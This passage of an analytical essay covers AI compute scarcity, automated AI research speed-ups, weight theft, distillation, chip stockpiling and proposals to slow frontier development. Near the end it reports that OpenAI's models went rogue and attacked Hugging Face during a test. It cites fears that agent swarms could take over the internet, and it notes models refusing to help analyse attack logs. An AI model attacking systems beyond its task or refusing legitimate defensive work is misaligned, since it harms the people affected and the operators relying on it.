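In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the main attempt to measure the elasticity and got two opposite answers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers replace each other easily, the companies should have responded by buying far more compute for each researcher. They did, which implied an elasticity of about 2.6.

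The second answer depends on what counts as a useful experiment. If a test has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest models, it costs more as those models grow, even though each operation gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this and got an elasticity close to zero from the same data. With the weights used above, quadrupling labour would multiply progress by about 2.5 on the first estimate and barely increase it on the second.

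Even a precise estimate from that decade's data might not apply to automated research, because companies were giving each researcher more and more compute. Automation would do the reverse, adding a great deal of labour to a limited supply of chips.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later paper, describes wild disagreement among experts over whether better algorithms can make up for scarce chips. Some expect AI systems to find better algorithms, which make better AI systems, until several years of progress happen in one. Others expect a lack of compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, to stop this loop. A developer could test this directly by giving some research teams a tenth of their usual compute and plenty of AI help, then checking how much they discover. The experiment would be expensive, and a company in a race has little reason to run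 it or publish the result.

### The METR study of Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether the company was improving its models faster and whether AI was the reason. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

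Readers can check only part of the result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

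The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues developed. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, since other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, the kind that a program can mark, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

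METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The researchers also saw no computing or data bottleneck at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

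A rival explanation is that reasoning training caused the acceleration, without more chips or AI doing the research. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer observes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. This would fit the smaller acceleration that METR found across all developers. However, METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't see, and still gave AI most of the credit for the pace in October.

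### What a doubling requires

If AI really doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made research far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on the study.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Going twice as fast means making two years' progress in one, which is 24 × 24, or 576-fold. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 144-fold. That is about 2.8 times their old pace, since 6^2.8 is roughly 144. In Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to grow 6.4-fold to achieve this alone.

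Cotra's range is four- to ninefold, and she raises her guess to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. They voted with emoji, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

If the elasticity were 0.5, labour alone could never produce that result, because progress could not exceed 2.2 times its old pace. So if the doubling is real and these growth rates are roughly right, either labour substitutes for compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's researchers also had more chips.

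### The case for extra chips

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli accepts for the sake of argument that AI made researchers more productive, but thinks a sensible company would then give them more chips for experiments. Researchers who can write code for ten experiments in the time they once needed for one want chips to run all ten. One employee told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training models, but not in the compute used for experiments.

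Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI multiplies labour by K, the company should also multiply research compute by K. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Measured in logarithms, labour provides 55 per cent of the gain and compute provides 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to extra compute, with the remaining 20 per cent due to some other cause.

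As Tadepalli acknowledges, the calculation makes the doubtful assumption that each additional chip costs the same as the last. A company in a hurry pays more for extra chips or takes them away from paying customers. If costs rise steeply, the company buys fewer chips, and AI accounts for a larger share of the joint gain. But for that share to reach 80 per cent, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of the amount. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 per cent even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

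Anthropic's costs rose in 2026, but apparently not that fast. Even on the highest estimate, its deal with SpaceX cost less than three times the 2024 rental price, after Anthropic's compute had doubled several times. Diverting chips from serving customers could have cost more, because Anthropic already had more demand than it could serve.

The larger gap in Tadepalli's case is that he has no figures for the extra research compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. Steady growth, such as the fourfold yearly rise in compute spending that You found, would not explain an acceleration, and part of each increase is offset because ideas are getting harder to find. Research compute must have grown faster than before, either because total compute did or because research got a larger share. Anthropic hasn't published that share. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between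 capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

METR and Tadepalli may also disagree less than it appears from their numbers. If Anthropic bought more research chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the purchase, but the gain still depended on the chips. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for predicting the effects of a shortage, because it separates out the part of the gain that would disappear without the chips.

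### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures AI ability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

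In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because β is above zero, efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing too. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth of time horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would stretch the doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

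To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. After the researchers allowed for differences between families and tests, a single slope relating time horizon to compute accounted for 91 per cent of the remaining variation in time horizon. But the relationship seemed to level off for the largest models, and with only 30 data points the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

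OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in 2025, implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects that agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend suggests.

The main model behind these delays assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research. This rules out self-sustaining software progress, because no amount of AI labour can speed up the research. The result is the same in an appendix that adds labour, as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. The delays would be shorter if AI made research labour grow much faster than compute. METR's finding is hard to explain with the main model. Without faster growth in training compute, the model allows Anthropic's pace to double only if research compute grew much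 faster, as Tadepalli believes it did.

The table shows what could happen if compute growth slows from 2.5-fold a year to 1.7-fold, about the rate that the IEA's electricity forecast implied. The calculations start with algorithms improving sixfold a year.

| Case | Yearly growth of compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.5 times | 6 times | 3,400 times |
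| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 1.7 times | 6 times | 1,060 times |
| Both slow in proportion | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 110 times |

If researchers could keep improving algorithms at the same pace despite the chip shortage, developers would have about two thirds less effective compute after three years than they would without the shortage. If algorithmic progress slowed along with growth in the chip supply, they would have 97 per cent less. Even then, a developer could train with 110 times as much effective compute as at the start of the three years.

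## What changes when the product can be copied?

A developer can copy a finished AI model in minutes, so a shortage of factories can't stop the model's abilities from spreading. But every running copy needs chips, so the shortage still limits how many copies anyone can run at once. Scarce chips therefore restrict work that needs thousands of copies, such as automated research, but hardly affect uses that need only a few, such as some cyberattacks.

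### Missiles, models and chips

A missile combines a design and scarce parts in one object. An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, which are separate from the scarce chips needed to run them.

| | Tomahawk missile | Model weights | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making one more | Almost three years from contract to first delivery | Minutes | Months, if the factories have room |
| Using it | Destroys it | Leaves it unchanged | Wears it out slowly |
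| Storing it | Lasts about 30 years | Lasts indefinitely, but better models soon appear | Lasts years, but loses value quickly |
| Stealing it | The owner loses it | The owner still has it | The owner loses it |

Heavy use of an AI model does not deplete it the way firing Tomahawks at Iran depleted American missile stocks. A model that has answered a billion questions works as well as it did before, and the chips it ran on are then free for other work. A developer could put all its chips on one urgent job for a week and then go back to using them for its customers.

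Unlike a blueprint, weights can also be used as soon as they are loaded onto enough chips. The hardware is the scarce part, much as fissile material stayed scarce after the design of the atomic bomb spread. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that the supply of AI hardware is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

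### Copying a model and running it

An illustration shows how different copying and running are. Suppose a model's weights fill a one-terabyte file, and a thief sends it over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. A byte is eight bits, so the transfer takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Suppose also that each running copy needs 16 chips and can work on 200 requests at once.

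| | Chips | Running copies | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 12.5 million |
| Thief | 1,000 | 62 | 12,400 |

After 13 minutes the thief has the same model as the owner but can do only a thousandth as much with it. To match the owner, the thief would have to buy or rent 999,000 more chips.

But the thief can do more than the number of copies suggests, because one copy can hold many conversations at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that talks to a hundred people as a hundred different virtual friends. Similarly, 62 copies could run thousands of AI agents, though fewer if each agent had a long, complicated job.

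Hardware spreads much more slowly. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to divert servers containing advanced American AI technology to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Smugglers have to move every server by ship, plane or truck, and customs officers can seize it on the way, which they can't do with a file sent over the internet.

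### Theft

No theft of a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed. The best-known leak happened in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

The closest recent case involved access to a model rather than theft of its weights. According to ASIS International, in April 2026 Anthropic investigated claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model it had shared with only 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. Such users would be running the model on chips Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could cut them off. Someone who stole the weights would have to find chips to run them on, but Anthropic could not shut down their copy.

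Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together. In August 2026 a judge upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Anyone who received those files would still need a company like TSMC to make the chips, so the theft does not ease the limit on production.

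Weights are a more tempting target, and developers have not always guarded them well. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or the company's own staff from stealing a model. Developers have tightened security since then. One simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying a terabyte takes more than nine days, which gives the owner time to notice.

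Stolen weights are most useful to a thief who already has the chips to run them. If Chinese companies have the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates, they could in principle run 175,000 copies of the illustrative model, nearly three times as many as its owner runs. A government that restricts chip exports but leaves its developers' weights poorly guarded could lose much of the advantage it hoped to keep.

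### Open release

Many developers give their weights away. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open model known. The model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to produce each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and would take about 21 minutes over the same 10-gigabit link.

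Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets its full capabilities but has to supply the hardware. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so just holding them takes 18 H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year, which a medium-sized company could afford but few university departments could. At 64 chips per copy, the owner of a million chips could run 15,625 copies, and someone with 1,000 chips could run 15.

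Even one copy can be valuable if its user needs to control it. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was investigating a break-in that July, Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model (James 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). That control also helps people with worse intentions, because a developer can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

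Open release could also weaken the race by making it less profitable. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out that a model close to the frontier that is 40 per cent cheaper and that users can modify puts pressure on American developers' prices and on the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If customers move to free copies, the company that paid to train the original has less money for the next one. But running the copies still requires chips, so cheap models could reduce spending on training while total demand for chips keeps growing.

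### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it learns some of the other model's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the owner's terms.

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The developers mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, faster than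 any arms factory could switch to copying a rival's new missile.

But 16 million exchanges are a small part of the data needed to train a model. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, the three companies together collected about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distilled answers are much more useful per token than ordinary web pages, and they can save a lot of post-training research. The recipient still has to pre-train a capable model on its own chips before the answers are of much use.

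The accusations about Kimi K3 show the same limit. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. Fable had come out only the month before (Nusca, 2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and a model that size takes many weeks to pre-train, so Moonshot had probably done most of that work before it could have used Fable. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). If both allegations are true, Moonshot still needed advanced American chips even though it could copy from Fable.

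In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale and calling this the core of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about seven months after R1. They may mean later versions of the two models, but the original R1 can't have learned from it. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Moonshot and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Anthropic has a stake in the argument too, since it wants strict export controls and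 competes with the companies it accuses. There is good evidence that large-scale distillation happened, but it is much less clear how far behind these companies would be without it.

Distillation also tends to leave the follower behind the leader. Kratsios himself wrote in April that it does not reproduce a model's full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A company can distil only a model it can query, so developers can protect an ability by keeping it to themselves, as Anthropic partly did with Mythos, but then they can't earn much from it.

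Milder defences also have drawbacks. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a customer whom a developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers and never know.

### Published methods and departing staff

Much of the knowledge behind AI models spreads openly. In 2024 DeepSeek published a technique called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. DeepSeek reported that one of its models needed 93 per cent less memory for this data than an earlier model. For a developer short of high-bandwidth memory, a method like this is almost as useful as more chips. According to Moonshot's model card, Kimi K3 uses a version of the technique in 24 of its 93 layers. Moonshot got the idea for free, but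 it had to write its own software, test the method at a larger scale and train the model.

Some knowledge never appears in papers because it comes from experience with what failed, so companies acquire it by hiring. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to recruit top researchers for Meta with very large pay packages. He also promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI, which suggests that good researchers know they could do little without chips. A company can hire a rival's staff in weeks, but Meta still had to provide the data centres they needed.

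In October 2026, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A recording could give a competitor ideas about what to build next, but the competitor would still need the chips to test them.

### Uses that need many copies, and uses that don't

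Serving the public takes many chips. Under the assumptions above, answering 10 million requests at once would take 50,000 copies of the model running on 800,000 chips. A thief with 1,000 chips could run a small business with a stolen model but couldn't replace ChatGPT.

Research by large teams of AI agents also depends on scale, because more agents can try more ideas and each promising idea needs chips for experiments. If the thief devoted all 1,000 chips to running agents, they would have none left to test what the agents proposed. The owner could split its chips evenly between agents and experiments and still have 500 times the thief's total for each. This is the main reason copying alone doesn't let a poor rival catch up.

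Shiller expects that over the next few decades, demand will limit the number of person-like AI systems more than compute will, partly because the computer industry has kept up with demand for half a century. That may well be right for 2050, but it is less helpful for the next few years, when memory makers expect shortages and new fabs take years to build.

For other uses, a few copies are enough. An attacker may need an AI model to find only one flaw in widely used software, because the same attack works on every computer with that flaw. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during a test (Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and nothing about the target required a million chips. Similarly, one correct answer about how to design a weapon is as useful as a thousand copies of it. The person who gets the answer may still lack the materials to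 build the weapon, in which case controls on those materials matter more than controls on chips.

Some harmful uses fall in between. An attack on one company may take a single copy, but searching the systems of ten thousand companies for a way in takes many more. Scale also helps defenders, who have to find and fix all their serious flaws while an attacker needs only one. A developer with many chips can look for flaws in widely used software before its rivals have an equally good model. Anthropic's decision to let the makers of critical technology use Mythos first fits this approach.

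Chinese models are about four to ten months behind the best American ones, and most of them are open. For uses that need only a few copies of a model, that delay protects the public more than any shortage of chips does, but only while the American lead lasts. Governments could use that time to repair software, but they can't expect to keep these models' abilities scarce.

### Why chips are poor things to stockpile

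Unlike a Tomahawk missile, which may deter an enemy while in storage, a chip is useful only when it is running. At $2 an hour, the owner of an unused H100 that cost roughly $30,000 gives up about $17,500 a year in rent, before subtracting electricity and other running costs.

AI chips lose value in storage. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a chip stored for three years is worth about 46 per cent of what it cost, and after five years 27 per cent. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, a five-year-old chip will use over five times as much as a new one. An owner short of power may have to scrap working chips to run better ones.

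Companies disagree about how long the hardware remains useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same month, Meta lengthened its own period to five and a half years. These are accounting estimates, and a longer period makes profits look better, so they are weak evidence of how long the chips stay useful.

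Physical failure is a smaller problem than obsolescence. While training Llama 3, Meta ran 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days and recorded 220 interruptions caused by faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, there would be about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so fewer than 9 per cent would need replacing each year.

A stockpile of chips also shrinks as a share of the world's total. Suppose a government stores a tenth of the world's AI computing power. If the total triples every year, as it did in 2025, the government's share falls below 0.4 per cent in three years. If the total grows only 1.7-fold a year, the share falls to 2 per cent in the same period.

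Chips keep their value better when new ones are scarce. The 2026 shortage raised rental prices even for older AI chips such as the H100, which first reached customers in 2022. A buyer who expects a blockade may also accept the loss in value, as Chinese companies apparently did when they stored high-bandwidth memory before the American controls. Stockpiling therefore makes more sense as the production limit tightens, though using the chips would nearly always be better than storing them.

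### When a new method reaches existing chips

A new AI ability can spread much faster than factories could deliver it, because copies of the model can run on chips that already exist. A developer that trains a model on 100,000 chips can then use those chips to run 6,250 copies at 16 chips each. The new model can be working at scale within days, whereas missiles of a new design are delivered slowly, starting with one.

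Better software can also increase the number of copies a developer can run. Suppose a new method lets each copy run on 8 chips instead of 16. The owner of a million chips can then run 125,000 copies instead of 62,500 as soon as its engineers have installed the software. Doubling the number of chips would require factories to make another million and new data centres to house them. By contrast, an army that wants to improve its missiles usually has to rebuild them one by one.

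AI developers could draw on a large supply of chips now used for other purposes. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in use. If a new method made some task much more valuable, a developer could rent chips from companies that use them for video or advertising. A tenth of the chips outside the five companies would be about a million H100e, nearly as many as Anthropic had. Anthropic's deal for xAI's Colossus 1 shows that a whole data centre can pass from one developer to another without any new chips being made.

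Idle chips are a smaller reserve but can be easier to release. If Beijing let in the 600,000 Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong, they could run 9,375 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each. Installation would probably take a few months, and the chips would need buildings and power. Even so, a government that tracked only Chinese factory output would not anticipate the increase.

Old hardware doesn't suit every new method. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to use four-bit numbers, which saves memory on any chip. But H100s have no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so they must convert the numbers first and lose some of the speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can compute with four-bit numbers directly. Developers gain less from reassigning old chips as they design their models around the latest ones.

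## Does scarcity make rivals race harder or make restraint easier?

Scarcity can make rivals race harder, because it gives each of them a reason to buy early and to use any lead before it disappears. It can also make restraint easier, because an agreement has fewer factories and data centres to cover. In 2026 the leading AI companies signed record contracts for computing while the heads of several of them called for slower progress. There is little direct evidence that the shortage caused either.

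### How a cap can raise total effort

In an all-pay contest, every rival pays for its effort, but only the winner gets the prize. AI development is partly like this, since a company that finishes second has still paid for its chips. Suppose the rival that makes the greater effort wins, and the prize is worth 100 to one rival and 40 to the other.

If either rival settled on a fixed effort, the other could beat it by a tiny margin, so both have to be unpredictable. The weaker rival won't go above 40, so the stronger one never needs to. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan, the stronger rival picks any effort from 0 to 40 with equal probability and averages 20. The weaker rival stays out 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way, so it averages 0.4 × 20 = 8. The expected total effort is 28.

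Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that limiting each rival's effort can raise their total effort. With a cap of 18, the weaker rival can match anything the stronger one does. A tie gives it an even chance of a prize worth 40, or 20 on average, for an effort of 18. Both rivals therefore exert the maximum effort, for a total of 36.

| Cap on each rival | Stronger rival's average effort | Weaker rival's average effort | Total | Weaker rival's chance of winning |
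|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 28 | 20% |
| 30 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 20% |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 50% |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

A cap below 14 lowers the total. A common limit on AI developers could therefore backfire if it were loose enough to bring back companies that had given up on catching the leaders, but a strict limit would slow the race. The danger is probably smaller than the model implies, because the second-best AI company can still earn a great deal.

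### Bidding for a fixed supply

Unlike this kind of cap, a chip shortage limits the total number of chips rivals can buy, so a rich company can still outbid a poor one.

Suppose factories can make 30 units of computing, and two companies spend $60 million and $30 million on them. The price settles at $3 million a unit, and the companies get 20 and 10 units. If both double their spending, the price doubles and they still get 20 and 10 units. Most of the extra spending becomes profit for suppliers, which helps explain how SK Hynix kept about 80 per cent of its third-quarter sales as operating profit. Higher prices can pay for new factories, but those take years to build.

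A company that can't buy more chips could also compete by moving chips from safety research to making stronger models, or by releasing a model after less testing. This would be the most dangerous response to a shortage, and outsiders would have trouble seeing it because companies publish little about how they use their chips.

### Buying before a rival can

When supply is fixed, a company that buys a chip also keeps it from a rival. Suppose two companies have 100 chips each, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the chips. If one company gets a newly made chip, its chance rises from 50 to about 50.25 per cent. If it instead outbids its rival for one of the existing 200, its chance rises to 50.5 per cent. This gain is about twice as large, so a company may want to buy chips before it can use them.

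Governments have deliberately bought scarce materials to keep them from rivals. During the Second World War, Britain, and later the United States, bought tungsten in Portugal and Spain partly to deny it to Germany, which needed it for machine tools and armour-piercing shells. Germany still got some, and the price in Portugal rose more than tenfold in a little over a year.

It is hard to find a clear case in 2026 of an AI company buying up supply to keep it from rivals. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments would fit that strategy, but the company already had more customers than it could serve, and any buyer who expects a shortage orders early. SpaceX did the opposite when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own AI business. The clearest attempt to keep supply from a rival is US policy on chip exports to China.

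### Using a lead before it closes

A temporary advantage can also encourage haste. One fear about the American missile shortage is that China might see this "window of vulnerability" as an opportunity. Similarly, an AI developer that expects its rivals to open new data centres soon has a reason to train its strongest model now.

But a lead can also give a company time to be careful. Suppose a follower is nine months behind and a shortage halves the pace of both companies. The follower then needs 18 months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader could use some of that time for testing. Whether it does depends partly on whether it thinks the lead will last.

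In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Amodei hopes that a leading company like his own can start a "race to the top" by showing rivals and their recruits that responsible practices work, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that this strategy makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that the available safety measures are still inadequate.

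One leading company recently held back. At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next flagship model until January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (2026). Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is only weak evidence that a company would give up a lead, because it is short and the shortage made it cheaper, with paying customers waiting for any chips Anthropic freed.

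### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best precedent for limiting a race by restricting the products that are slowest to build and easiest to see. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed it in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty also stopped most new capital ship construction for ten years, and the signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

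The treaty had no inspectors. Governments notified each other when they replaced a ship, and foreign naval attachés could check much of this for themselves, because a battleship took years to build and only a few yards could do it. All five governments also wanted to save money after the war.

Competition then shifted to cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies quickly began building cruisers up to those limits. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser numbers in 1927, and Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits only in 1930. Some countries also cheated on size, including Italy, whose Zara-class cruisers were well over 10,000 tons.

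Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons, hiding one behind rope screens. American intelligence knew that Japan was building new battleships but badly underestimated their size. The treaty had restrained the most expensive part of the naval race for about fourteen years, but only while the main powers thought their shares were acceptable.

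### Tracking the chips

AI chips are small and easy to move, but they come from very few factories. Governments could therefore register each chip when it leaves the factory and require owners to report when they sell or scrap it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit adds a way to check what the chips are used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it is training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the snapshots match the record.

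The sample can be small. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 1,000 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 5,000 is

0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.7%

Checking a random sample of registered chips would catch the run more than 99 times in 100, provided the chips' records were accurate. But the sample wouldn't include smuggled chips, and companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, before any such register existed.

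Checking a chip's location would help counter smuggling. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from that computer. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way of verifying their location. According to Mowshowitz, it is one of three bills that Amodei supports.

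Epoch AI's estimates show that satellites can find very large data centres, but a cheat could use a smaller one and train for longer. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days. The site would need only about 17 megawatts, so from above it would look like any other medium-sized data centre.

### Amodei's proposals

Slowing down became a mainstream position among AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Amodei gave two reasons for it in his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research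 before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

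According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf himself doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The November essay outlines a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pace progress at the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither possible nor desirable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that he wants companies to wait for a period after training a new model before using their most advanced internal models to develop stronger AI.

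### Pachocki's common limits

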